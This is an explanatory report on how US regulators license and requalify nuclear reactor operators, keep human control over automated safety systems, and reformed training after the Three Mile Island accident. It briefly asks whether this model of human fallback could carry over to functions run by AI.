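# Licensing and Requalifying Nuclear Reactor Operators: How Human Control Is Kept in Automated Plants, and Whether the Model Transfers to AI-Run Functions

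## What reactor operators do and what the plant does by itself

A nuclear reactor operator works a reactor's controls from the plant's control room. In the United States, every operator must hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that also licenses the plants. Applicants must pass a written examination and a practical test, and licence holders must take a further examination every year. The plants can stop their own chain reaction within seconds and start their own emergency cooling. The NRC still requires licensed operators, mostly because a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

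### How a pressurized-water reactor makes heat

About two-thirds of American power reactors are pressurized-water reactors, according to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017). The rest boil water inside the reactor. In both types, the heat comes from fission. An atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Most of those neutrons escape or are absorbed by materials that do not split. When just enough remain for each fission to cause one more, the reaction continues at a steady rate. Engineers call this state "critical", and it is the normal condition of a working reactor.

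Pumps push water past the fuel to carry away its heat. A pressure of more than 2,200 pounds per square inch keeps the water liquid at over 600°F. The hot water flows through thousands of tubes in a steam generator. Outside the tubes, a separate supply of water at lower pressure boils into steam, which spins the turbine, condenses and returns to boil again. Because the tubes keep the two circuits apart, the turbine side holds little or no radioactive material. According to the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*, roughly a hundred systems support these two circuits.

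The reactor water also slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium. Hot water is less dense and slows them less well, so a rise in temperature reduces power. When operators let more steam out of the steam generators, cooler water returns to the core and power rises to match. Control rods and boron dissolved in the water both absorb neutrons, so operators can also change power by moving the rods or adjusting the amount of boron. Some by-products of fission absorb neutrons too and can shift the reactor's power without any operator action, which is one reason somebody has to watch it.

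### Why switching it off is not enough

A reactor trip, also called a scram, inserts all the control rods into the core in 2 to 4 seconds. The fission chain reaction can then no longer sustain itself, and most of the heat production stops.

After shutdown, the reactor still produces decay heat. The fragments of split atoms are radioactive and give off heat as they decay, regardless of the control rods' position (Touran 2011). The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, an online reference text, gives this heat as roughly 7% of the reactor's previous operating power at first, falling to about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. Touran, a nuclear engineer, gives slightly lower figures of 6 to 7% at first and under 1% within a day. The exact share depends on how long the reactor had been running and at what power. After the first day, the heat declines much more slowly.

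A reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces 70 just after the trip, about 20 an hour later and about 10 the next day. Ten megawatts can boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces that water, the fuel heats up. The metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, are normally about 650°F on the outside. They can be damaged above 1,800°F. If they stay above 2,200°F, the damage is serious and the metal reacts with water to produce hydrogen, which is flammable.

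The plant must therefore keep removing heat long after the chain reaction has ended. In an ordinary shutdown, it does this in two stages. At first, auxiliary pumps send water from a storage tank to the steam generators, where it boils, and the operators release the steam to the condenser, or to the atmosphere if the condenser is out of service. Once temperature and pressure have fallen far enough, the residual heat removal system takes over. It passes reactor water through a heat exchanger, where a second loop of water picks up the heat and passes it to a third, which carries it out to the environment. Both stages depend on pumps, valves and a supply of water, so people or equipment must maintain the reactor's safe state, the condition in which it can do no harm.

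### What happens automatically

Much of a plant's routine regulation is automatic. For example, a tank called the pressurizer, which holds steam above water, regulates pressure. When pressure falls, electric heaters switch on and boil more water. When it rises, a cold spray condenses some of the steam, and relief valves open if the spray is not enough. The protection system trips the reactor only if pressure keeps falling past a set limit. More than one instrument must show the same bad reading before the system acts, so a single faulty gauge cannot shut the plant down.

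Emergency cooling also starts by itself. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses water, an emergency signal lines up high-pressure pumps to inject borated water from a large storage tank. Other pumps cover intermediate and low pressures. Each of these systems has two pumps, either of which can do the work alone, and diesel generators power them if the normal supply fails. The plant also has tanks that need no electricity, because compressed nitrogen pushes their water into the reactor once its pressure has dropped low enough. In the containment, the reinforced building around the reactor, sprays come on automatically to cool the steam and lower the pressure.

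In one newer design on file with the NRC, a single safeguards signal trips the reactor, stops the coolant pumps, opens the path for emergency water and begins containment isolation, which closes the lines through the building's wall. An operator can also send this signal by hand, but the manual signal passes through the same logic as the automatic one. The push-button's value as a backup therefore depends on which failures would disable both.

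### What people do

The NRC tells its trainees that American plants need human intervention to keep running, and that they shut down automatically in a serious accident. That is accurate, but it leaves out most of what happens after the shutdown.

Operators do most of the work of starting a reactor, and they put its automation into service. Their tasks in one NRC chapter on plant operations include starting the coolant pumps, making the emergency systems ready, taking the reactor critical, connecting the generator to the grid and switching the steam generators' water-level control to automatic. They also decide on power changes. According to the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, except in an emergency, the supervisor approves each change, a second licensed operator should check it, and the crew uses only one method of changing power at a time.

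Operators also diagnose faults. A control room has hundreds of alarms, each tied to one measurement, so the crew has to work out when a single event has set off many of them. Normally, an operator who gets an unexpected alarm checks other instruments to see whether it is real and follows a written procedure for it. After a trip, so many alarms may sound that crews suspend this routine. They pick out the alarms that point to a failing safety system or worsening plant conditions and leave those that are normal for the situation. When several alarms come in together, the operator reports the likely common cause, such as a lost electrical supply, instead of reading out the list.

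Operators also manage long-term cooling. In a normal cooldown, they choose where the steam goes and start the residual heat removal system when conditions allow. Cooling is harder after a large break because the tank that feeds emergency injection eventually runs empty. Pumps then draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment and send it through a heat exchanger and back to the core. The NRC assigns both low-pressure injection and ordinary shutdown cooling to the residual heat removal system, so a fault in that system can affect both.

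Finally, people step in when equipment fails. Plant procedures typically let operators act at once, without asking permission, to trip a reactor whose safety is in jeopardy, to start a safety system that failed to start, or to take manual control of a failed controller when time is short. A fire can disable several pieces of equipment at once, and many companies' fire plans rely on operators going to particular places in the plant and working equipment by hand. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if no action within them would adequately protect the public. The departure must be reported to the NRC within an hour. Automatic systems have no equivalent to this power, because a protection system can only do what its designers foresaw.

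The division of work between automation and crew therefore depends more on timing than on danger. Automation handles the first seconds, when no person could act fast enough, and the crew takes over for the hours afterwards, when the plant may be in a condition its designers did not exactly foresee.

### The control-room crew

A crew is always on shift, including nights and holidays. The NRC's operations manual gives an example of a crew for a plant with one reactor, running at power. Titles vary by company, and the numbers here are larger than the legal minimum for licensed staff.

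| Position | Number | NRC licence | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift manager | 1 | Senior operator | Answers for the safe operation of the whole plant; declares an emergency and directs the first response |
| Unit supervisor | 1 | Senior operator | Commands the reactor unit and directs the operators at the panels |
| Shift technical advisor | 1 | Not required | Advises on reactor physics and heat removal when conditions are abnormal |
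| Unit operators | 2 | Operator | One stays at the reactor controls; the other runs tests and follows up alarms |
| Non-licensed operators | 6 | None | Make rounds and work equipment outside the control room |
| Fire brigade leader | 1 | Operator or senior operator | Leads the fire team |

The arrangement keeps at least one person free to watch. The operator at the controls must stay there until a colleague takes over, and plants may restrict phone and internet use in that area. The second unit operator is there partly to handle jobs that would distract the first.

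The technical advisor does something similar for the crew as a whole. The NRC created the post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so that each shift would include somebody who understood the physics. In *Task I.A.1*, which deals with staffing, the NRC explained that it was strengthening crews because complex disturbances place high demands on control room staff. Someone who is not working the panels has a better chance of noticing that the crew has misunderstood the plant's condition.

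Non-licensed operators check and operate equipment elsewhere in the plant for the control room staff. If a valve doesn't respond to its switch, one of them walks to it.

### Design, licence and repeated testing

The regime that keeps these people capable has three layers, and each covers a weakness in the others.

Even a skilled operator can take over only if the panels show what the reactor is doing, there is a switch that works, and there is a procedure for using it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had companies review their control rooms in detail. Plants added diagrams of the piping to the panels and gave duplicate safety systems their own colours. They also rewrote emergency procedures around symptoms, so that crews could begin to respond to what they saw on the instruments.

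The licence belongs to an individual. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), the NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows an operator to manipulate the controls and a senior operator to also direct others who do. "Controls" here means only the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power or its chain reaction. Trainees may manipulate them only under the direction and in the presence of a licence holder. The company that runs the plant, which the rule calls the facility licensee, must request the examination and certify that the applicant has finished its training, but the NRC decides whether to grant the licence.

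A licence shows only that an operator was competent when tested. Ordinary work will not maintain that skill, because crews almost never meet the events that matter most. Operators are therefore retrained and retested repeatedly, a process known as requalification. *Nuclear Worker Training* (Lochbaum, 2016), written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reported that control-room operators routinely spend every sixth week in retraining. They spend part of that time on a simulator, a full-scale replica of their own control room with a computer in place of the reactor. Before the Three Mile Island accident, many companies had no simulator and sent their operators away to use a vendor's. Operators must also work a minimum number of hours on shift each quarter, so that long periods at a desk do not count as experience.

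Nuclear plants are therefore a long-running case of human fallback, in which people remain able to run a function, or bring it to a safe state, when its automation fails or someone withdraws it. What keeps people able to control a system that normally runs without them, and can other industries, including those that hand their operations to artificial intelligence, copy the arrangement? Reactor operators know what the safe state is, and the heat they have to remove after shutdown falls by the hour. Operators in other industries may not have these advantages.

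## Three Mile Island: why licensed operators failed

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the reactor at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Emergency cooling started automatically two minutes into the event. Less than three minutes later, a licensed operator cut off most of it because he believed the reactor had too much water. The reactor was actually losing water, and over the next few hours much of its core overheated and broke up.

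President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to find out what went wrong. It is usually called the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, John Kemeny. Much of the American system for training and testing operators goes back to its findings and those of other inquiries.

### The first eight minutes

The reactor was running at 97% of full power. At 36 seconds past four, a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and others followed. The likely cause was water leaking into the air lines that operated the valves on a water purifier. This had happened at least twice before, and the facility licensee, Metropolitan Edison, had not fixed it.

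The turbine shut down within two seconds. The steam generators were now taking less heat from the reactor water, which grew hotter, expanded and squeezed the steam at the top of the pressurizer. The relief valve there opened to let steam out through a drain pipe. The reactor shut down automatically eight seconds after the first pump stopped. All of this was a normal response to losing the pumps.

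The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, once the pressure had fallen back, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel indicated that the electrical power holding the valve open had gone off. The light did not show the valve's actual position, and the operators assumed the valve had shut.

Closed valves also kept emergency water from reaching the steam generators. Three emergency pumps had started automatically, and fourteen seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. He did not notice two lights showing that the valve on each supply line was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. Craig Faust, one of the two operators at the panels, found the closed valves at eight minutes and opened them. The delay had no significant effect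 on the outcome, but it distracted the crew from other problems.

Meanwhile, the pressure in the reactor was falling and the water level in the pressurizer was rising. Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure started two high-pressure injection pumps, which together delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level kept rising, and about two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, the other operator at the panels, shut down one pump and throttled the second to less than 100 gallons a minute. A minute after that, the water in the reactor began to boil.

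### Why cutting the cooling looked right

The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so crews judged how much water the reactor held by the level in the pressurizer. This works as long as the only steam in the system is the cushion at the top of the pressurizer. During the accident, water and steam were escaping from the top of the pressurizer, and steam was also forming in the reactor. The steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the system was losing water.

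The crew could have inferred from the pressure and temperature together that the reactor's water was boiling. Water boils at roughly 650°F at the reactor's normal pressure and at about 555°F at half that pressure. The panels displayed both readings, but the Kemeny Commission noted that nothing directly showed when the combination meant boiling. An operator had to work it out while more than 100 alarms were going off. Faust later told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

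The crew's instructors had taught them to guard against a different danger and never let the system "go solid", meaning fill completely with water. Because water barely compresses, a system without a cushion of steam is hard to control, and a small change in volume may raise the pressure enough to cause damage. To someone with that training, the obvious response to a rising water level and an extra 1,000 gallons a minute was to reduce the water in the system. Frederick told the Commission he had thought that "we were soon going to have a solid system". The crew then drained more water through the plant's let-down line.

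Once they had settled on this explanation, they read later signs to fit it or missed their meaning.

| Sign | How the crew took it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Drain pipe from the relief valve at 230°F or more | Heat left over from the valve's first opening | The valve was still open |
| 4:11 a.m.: high water in the containment sump | Water from an unknown source | Coolant had overflowed the relief valve's drain tank |
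| 4:20 a.m.: neutron count above normal | Not recognised | Steam was displacing water in the core |
| Temperature and pressure rising in the containment | A reason to turn on coolers and fans | Steam was escaping from the reactor |
| Soon after 5 a.m.: coolant pumps shaking violently | A risk of damage to the pumps and pipes | The pumps were moving steam mixed with water |

The drain pipe's temperature was the plainest of these signs. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as evidence of an open relief valve, and recorded data show the pipe reached 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered normal readings of about 198°F, sometimes just over 200°F. In *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Hanauer (1982) counts running the plant with that leak among the human errors behind the accident, because it hid the sign of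 a stuck valve. Three of the eight errors he lists were made before the accident began.

Because the coolant pumps were shaking, the crew shut down two at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. They were again following their training, but shutting down the pumps stopped the forced flow of water through the core. At 6:22 the block valve, a backup that isolates the relief valve, was closed. Witnesses disagree about whose idea it was. Frederick at one point credited a supervisor from the next shift, and at another said the crew could think of nothing else to try. The crew didn't turn high-pressure injection back on for nearly another hour, and then left it on for only 18 minutes. By that time as much as two-thirds of the core had been above the water.

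The Kemeny Commission estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. Nearly all of the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant, but the Commission put the cost of the accident at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, or more if the reactor was beyond repair. It also found that the crew would have prevented the core damage, despite the stuck valve, if they had left the injection alone.

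A model by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, which Hanauer applies to reactor crews, helps to explain how trained people came to do this. Rasmussen distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised and almost unconscious, and operators prepare for it through drills and memorised first actions. In rule-based behaviour, which procedures support, a person recognises a situation and follows a remembered or written rule. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no rule fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of the system's physics. At Three Mile Island the crew applied a familiar rule about pressurizer level when it needed to reason about boiling water.

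### A standard the plant had met

The NRC had licensed all four of the men who handled the early stages of the accident. According to the Kemeny Commission, the plant's training programme conformed to the NRC's standard, and its licence candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's examinations and operating tests. The Commission still called the training inadequate and said it had contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident.

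Both findings can be true because the standard allowed shallow training. Candidates had to pass written and oral examinations, as Lochbaum notes, but the pass mark was an average, so someone could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify. The NRC set no minimum education for operators and no qualifications for their instructors. Its licensing branch mostly prepared and gave the initial examinations and did not regularly review the training programmes in depth. At Three Mile Island the instructors decided what to teach themselves and had no more formal education than their students. The station manager and the unit superintendent took no part in the training, and neither had to hold a senior operator's licence.

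The operators' good exam scores are some of the most useful evidence from the accident because they make it hard to argue that Metropolitan Edison had simply hired weak operators. They also show that an examination can certify people for years without testing the knowledge they will need.

The simulator the crew had trained on had a similar gap. It belonged to Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, and its exercises did not prepare operators for accidents with several failures at once. The Kemeny Commission also found that it could not show the pressurizer level rising while the reactor's pressure fell. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, was baffled by this combination when he reached the control room at about 4:45. He told the Commission that level and pressure "have always performed consistently". Babcock & Wilcox's training staff had little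 contact with its reactor designers, who were better placed to know that the two could move in opposite directions.

The standard was shallow partly because the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on large pipe breaks, which happen too quickly for operators to do much. An operator's understanding of an emergency seems less important if automation has to handle all of it. Small breaks develop slowly and give operators time to help or do harm. A 1974 government study of reactor risk had already found that small breaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission wrote that, by the study's figures, the country had run reactors long enough by 1979 to expect an accident like Three Mile Island.

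The NRC commissioned a separate inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, which reported in 1980. According to Hanauer's summary, Rogovin's group thought the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management, not hardware. It said the NRC had virtually ignored operator training and the design of controls for human use. It attributed the operators' errors to things outside their control, including poor procedures, misleading instruments and site managers' lack of diagnostic skill. Hanauer, who was on the NRC's staff, wrote that he had seen nothing to convince him this was wrong.

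### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same thing had happened eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with high-pressure injection, apparently because the level was rising. They were luckier than the Three Mile Island crew because the reactor was at only 9% power, so it had far less decay heat to remove, and because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

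Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC both investigated the event. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memo that at full power it would quite possibly have uncovered the core, and he urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official warned about the likelihood of this kind of operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, sent his own analysis to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. None of these warnings led to new instructions for the plants.

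The Kemeny Commission described this as a lack of "closure," meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure the answers reached the crews who needed them. This failure was different from poor teaching, because even an excellent instructor at Three Mile Island could not have taught a lesson that the supplier and the regulator had not passed on.

The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island worked for different companies, but they saw the same readings and made the same mistake, which suggests that the cause was something they shared. The Commission accepted that inappropriate operator action had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it did not consider "operator error" the fundamental cause. It concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island had been "eventually inevitable".

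### The reforms and the failures behind them

In its final report of October 1979, the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force wrote that "safe design" and "safe operation" do not exist separately, and that the industry had focused overwhelmingly on design. The reforms that followed were mostly meant to correct that imbalance.

The biggest change to emergency procedures was in how crews used them. The older procedures were organised by event, so operators had to identify the accident before they could find the matching instructions. A crew that misidentified it would follow the wrong instructions or none. The instructions themselves were also poor. The procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve, and the plant's procedures contained no guidance on overriding automatic injection.

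Under the symptom-based procedures that replaced the older ones, the crew repeatedly checks a short list of safety functions, such as whether the chain reaction has stopped, the core is being cooled, heat has a way out and there is enough water. They act on whichever function is in trouble, even if they do not yet know the cause. In Rasmussen's terms, the procedure writers did much of the knowledge-based reasoning beforehand, with time and engineers to help, and gave the crew a rule to follow. With such a procedure, the crew at Three Mile Island could have responded to boiling in the reactor before anyone thought of the relief valve.

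The post of shift technical advisor was a response to the failure of diagnosis, since the four men on duty had been busy with alarms and had no such advisor to consult. The accident only partly supports this reform. Kunder, who had technical responsibilities, arrived 45 minutes in with a fresh eye and did not recognise the leak either. The Kemeny Commission found that managers and engineers also struggled to work out what was happening. An advisor helps only if he has learned what such an accident looks like, so advisors need the same training reforms as operators.

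Those reforms began at once. The NRC set specific experience requirements and had every company improve its operators' training. Its staff proposed more teaching on heat transfer and on how reactors respond to disturbances, more simulator work, and higher pass marks. In 1980 the NRC also set a minimum mark for each part of the written examination, so candidates who failed the part on emergency procedures could no longer pass on a good average.

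Correcting the simulators took longer. The NRC published a study of their weaknesses in June 1980 and issued requirements for correcting them in April 1981. Congress then directed the NRC, in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 (42 USC 10226), to set rules or guidance for simulator training, both for new applicants and for operators renewing their qualification. The act also called for operating tests on simulators, requalification examinations given by the NRC, and requirements for companies' teaching programmes.

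The NRC carried out much of this in its 1987 rewrite of the operator rules. The new rule required the operating test to use either a plant-referenced simulator, a replica of the operators' own plant rather than a supplier's general model, or another device the NRC had approved. To renew a six-year licence, an operator also had to pass a requalification examination given by the NRC itself, a requirement the agency dropped in 1994.

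The power companies responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Two of its planned tasks closely matched failures at Three Mile Island. It would study events at every plant and pass on the lessons, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse, and it would accredit training programmes and certify instructors. The Task Force welcomed INPO but pointed out that its members had two motives, public safety and corporate finances, and that the NRC would have to decide how far to rely on it.

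In 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement that left the content of training largely to INPO's accreditation. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that the 1982 statute called for binding requirements. The NRC issued a training rule in 1993, fourteen years after the accident.

### Better preparation or less power to override

Most of these reforms assume that the operators failed because others had prepared them badly. The accident could also support giving operators less power. The automatic system correctly started injection, and an operator cut it back. A lock that kept injection running for the first half hour would have made the crew's mistaken belief nearly harmless, and Davis-Besse suggests that many crews would have made the same mistake.

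This argument works well for high-pressure injection in the first half hour, but less well for the rest of the accident. No automatic system detected the stuck valve or closed the block valve behind it. The emergency feedwater pumps started as designed, but closed valves blocked their flow until Faust opened the valves. Injection also has to stop at some point, and a simple lock cannot distinguish a leak from other causes of low pressure. Injection starts on low pressure, which can come from a leak but also from water shrinking as it cools after an ordinary trip. If there is no leak and injection runs on, it fills the system and creates the problem the operators had learned to fear.

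The Task Force described the history of commercial nuclear power as an attempt to build a fail-safe machine, with automatic systems and interlocks that limited what operators could do in an emergency. It believed this emphasis had led the industry to pay too little attention to the people still working in the plants. Hanauer also warned that moving a function from people to machines in a finished plant may require an expensive redesign and disruptive changes to training and procedures.

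Training helped cause the accident, which complicates the case for better training. More hours of the same teaching on the same simulator might have made Frederick cut the injection sooner. Training improves a crew's chances only if its designers know what the plant can do, and they may not find out until the same thing has happened at another plant. Neither the accident nor its precursor can show how a well-trained crew would handle an event that its training did not anticipate.

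In practice the NRC drew on both readings. Within weeks of the accident, it told crews at similar plants to leave automatic injection running until the reactor water was well below its boiling point, and not to rely on pressurizer level alone. Operators could still turn injection off, but only when measurements met a stated condition. Plants then added a display of the margin to boiling, which the crew in 1979 had to work out themselves.

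This seems the better answer, because it limits the specific mistake and still lets people act when the automation is wrong or incomplete. It also requires someone to decide, for each action, when a crew can be trusted to step in. The Task Force expected that, with better preparation of operators, regulators would move from asking how to account for operator error to asking how much credit to allow for operator action.

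## Deciding which actions stay in human hands

A plant's safety analysis lists possible accidents and shows how the plant would keep each one within limits. For each step of the response, the designer chooses whether a machine or a person will act. If the analysis relies on a person, the step is a credited manual action, and the company must convince the NRC that its crews can perform it in time.

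Regulations fix some of the division of work before this analysis starts. The NRC's rules reserve the reactor's controls for licensed operators and set a minimum number of these operators for each shift. Other rules require a control room, a second place from which to shut the plant down, and a way to start the automatic protection by hand.

### Who may touch the controls

Section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations attaches conditions to every plant's operating licence. Under paragraph (i), the company may let only licensed operators, senior operators and supervised trainees manipulate the controls.

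Because the rules define "controls" narrowly, paragraph (j) covers other equipment that affects the reactor's power indirectly. Opening a steam valve, for example, can raise the power without anyone moving a control rod. A person may operate such equipment only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

Paragraph (k) requires a licensed person at the controls whenever the reactor is operating, and paragraph (l) requires the company to name senior operators to direct the others. Paragraph (m) sets the numbers. The NRC published this staffing rule in July 1983, in response to Three Mile Island, so that every shift would have enough licensed people for an emergency as well as for normal running. These are the minimums for a site with one reactor:

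| Condition of the reactor | Senior operators | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 2 | 2 |
| Cold shutdown or refuelling | 1 | 1 |

"Operating" includes every condition except cold shutdown and refuelling. A reactor that has tripped but is still hot counts as operating, so the full crew has to stay while decay heat is highest. Whenever the reactor is operating, one senior operator must be in the control room in addition to the person at the controls. When workers move fuel in the core, a senior operator with no other duties must supervise them directly.

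The crew sizes in the table do not depend on how automated a plant is. A company that wants a smaller crew must apply for an exemption and support it with evidence, according to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*. Section 50.54 also prohibits automatic load following, in which a plant changes its output in response to outside signals. A newer set of rules permits it under certain conditions, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates.

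### The control room and the panel outside it

General Design Criterion 19 is one of the basic design rules that the NRC's predecessor issued in 1971. It requires a control room from which people can run the plant normally and keep it safe in an accident, including one in which the reactor loses its cooling water. The room must have enough radiation protection for the crew to stay in it without anyone receiving more than 5 rem over the whole accident, about what American rules allow a radiation worker in a year.

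The same criterion covers the loss of the control room, for example to fire or smoke. Equipment elsewhere in the plant must let the crew promptly bring the reactor to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the water is still hot and under pressure. The crew must also have the instruments and controls to keep the reactor in that state, and a way to cool it fully later using suitable procedures.

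Plants usually put much of this equipment on a remote shutdown panel. The panel has far fewer controls than the main control room because the crew needs it only to shut down the reactor and remove heat. It is useful only if its circuits don't depend on the abandoned control room, so plants typically fit transfer switches that disconnect that room's wiring. This prevents a fire-damaged cable from sending false commands to a pump or valve.

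### Starting protection by hand

IEEE 279 and IEEE 603, two industry standards that the NRC has written into its rules, require that operators be able to manually start the protective actions that the plant starts automatically. The operator must be able to start a whole function, such as a reactor trip or containment isolation, without operating each valve and pump separately. Manual starting should also depend on as little equipment as possible, since each extra component can fail.

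A manual trigger helps when an operator sees trouble before the automatic system reaches its set limit, or when the instruments that should trigger that system have failed. It helps less if the fault is in the logic that turns a signal into action, because in some designs the manual and automatic signals both pass through that logic.

### A fault that every copy shares

Duplicate channels in a protection system guard against broken parts but not against a design mistake, because every channel contains the same mistake.

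Digital systems make this problem harder. Most are too complex to test completely, so a defect can go unnoticed for years. Because their channels may run identical software, an unusual combination of plant conditions can then trigger the defect in every channel at once. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, 2024) calls this a common-cause failure. It could prevent emergency cooling from starting, or start equipment when it isn't needed.

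The NRC considers such failures too unlikely to belong among the accidents a plant must be designed for, but it accepts that normal methods of analysis cannot predict how likely they are. One approach for the company is to assume that the failure has happened and work out, with realistic assumptions, how the plant would respond to each accident in its safety analysis.

It may first try to rule the failure out by building the protection system from parts that work differently, each able to do the whole job alone. It can also use testing, but the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, which is practical only for a simple device. The NRC will also consider other methods, such as a timer that does not depend on the system's software and puts equipment into its safe state.

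If the failure is still possible, the company can provide a diverse backup, meaning one that the same fault is unlikely to disable. Many plants already have a separate automatic system that shuts down the reactor when the normal trip fails, and the company may be able to use that. The company can also install a new automatic system or rely on the crew to act. The NRC accepts automatic or manual action if it comes soon enough.

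The company may instead show that the plant could tolerate the failure. In an accident, for instance, radiation doses from the release would have to stay within the NRC's guidelines and the containment would have to remain intact. The company may also argue from risk, because the NRC treats a failure as not significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the chance of a large early release.

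The last of the policy's four points contains the most important provision for human control. Veil's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2023), a memo from the NRC's reactor office, sets out the current text. The main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the new digital system and different enough not to share its faults. The crew must be able to use them to monitor and start the plant's critical safety functions. For the reactors now running, these functions include stopping the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough water in the reactor, and isolating and protecting the containment.

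An automatic backup alone does not satisfy this point. A company may propose a different arrangement only if the plant's design is comparably safe. Manual control of these functions is therefore the default, and the company must justify leaving it out.

These requirements may also have slowed the replacement of old equipment. Idaho National Laboratory found, in a report for the Department of Energy, that some plants had put off digital upgrades because common-cause failure was difficult to deal with. They kept analogue systems that were expensive to maintain and had fewer suppliers each year. According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), regulators abroad also see a need for diversity, but they accept various ways of showing that a plant is protected.

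### What independence means physically

In a digital protection system, a signal travels from a sensor to the software and then to a pump or valve. A manual switch that feeds into the software fails when the software does, so the NRC expects the switch to connect between the equipment that could fail and the pump or valve.

The displays also have to work when the system fails. To know when to start emergency cooling by hand, the crew needs a reading of pressure or water level that reaches the panel without passing through the failed system.

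Two systems that look separate can still share a power supply, a communications module or the engineering tool that technicians use to maintain both, and any of these can carry a fault from one system to the other. Where manual and automatic commands go to the same valve, a device called a priority module may decide which command takes effect, so the company has to show that a fault in the module would not block both.

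The backup could be a second digital system of a different design. Veil's memo confirms that the displays and controls need not be hardwired, meaning connected by dedicated wires with no software in between. They also need not meet the highest safety grade, as long as they are reliable enough for the job.

Some actions have always been manual, and these can also depend on the failed system. When a steam generator tube ruptures, reactor water leaks into the turbine side of the plant. The crew has to work out which steam generator is damaged, isolate it and lower the reactor's pressure to stop the leak. If the instruments and valve controls for those steps run on the same digital system as the automatic protection, a single defect could disable both the protection and the crew's response.

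A partial failure can be worse than a complete one. The NRC gives the example of an emergency cooling system that only partly starts while the display shows a full start. Operators may take longer to find and correct this than if nothing had started. A simpler version of the problem occurred at Three Mile Island, where a panel light led the crew to think the relief valve had shut.

### Showing that a crew can act in time

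Operators can have sound controls and displays for an action and still take too long to complete it. Chapter 18 of the NRC's review plan (2016) gives reviewers a method for checking whether operators can act in time. The method is guidance, so a company may use another if it can justify it.

The time margin is the time available for an action minus the time required. The time available is how long the plant can go without the action before it passes a safety limit, and engineers get it by analyzing how the plant behaves in the accident. The time required is how long the crew needs to notice the problem, diagnose it and finish the action.

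To estimate how long the action would take, analysts break it into small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking that a valve is open and starting a pump. They add time for talking to colleagues and for walking to equipment elsewhere in the plant. They can count on only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work in that accident, and only the minimum crew that the plant's licence requires. If the action needs more people, the estimate must include the time to call them in.

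The margin has to cover errors in the estimate and errors by the crew. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin to the time the crew would need to recover from the worst single mistake it could plausibly make. For complex situations, or when less than 30 minutes separates the time required from the time available, reviewers look more closely and expect at least two different methods to be used to check the estimate.

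People who did not do the original analysis then check it. They may walk through the steps with operators at a mock-up of the panel or use a partial simulator. The final test runs in real time on a plant-referenced simulator. At an existing plant, every crew takes part, and the licensed operators must hold current licences for that reactor. Actions outside the control room must be tried on the real equipment or an accurate copy, with allowance for poor lighting, locked doors and other conditions the accident might cause.

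The crews' average time must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. The second criterion is needed because an average that includes several fast crews can hide a slow one, and the slow crew may be the one on duty.

If the crews fail, the company has to change its approach and repeat the analysis and testing. It might improve a display, shorten a procedure or move a control closer. The NRC tells its reviewers that automation should be considered if no manual strategy works. The company cannot rely on an action in its safety analysis if crews have failed to perform it in time, so some other part of the plant has to perform that function.

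### The calculation applied to Three Mile Island

The times recorded at Three Mile Island show how this works, though they are not a licensing calculation, because nobody had set these limits in advance and the crew lacked the procedures and displays that came later.

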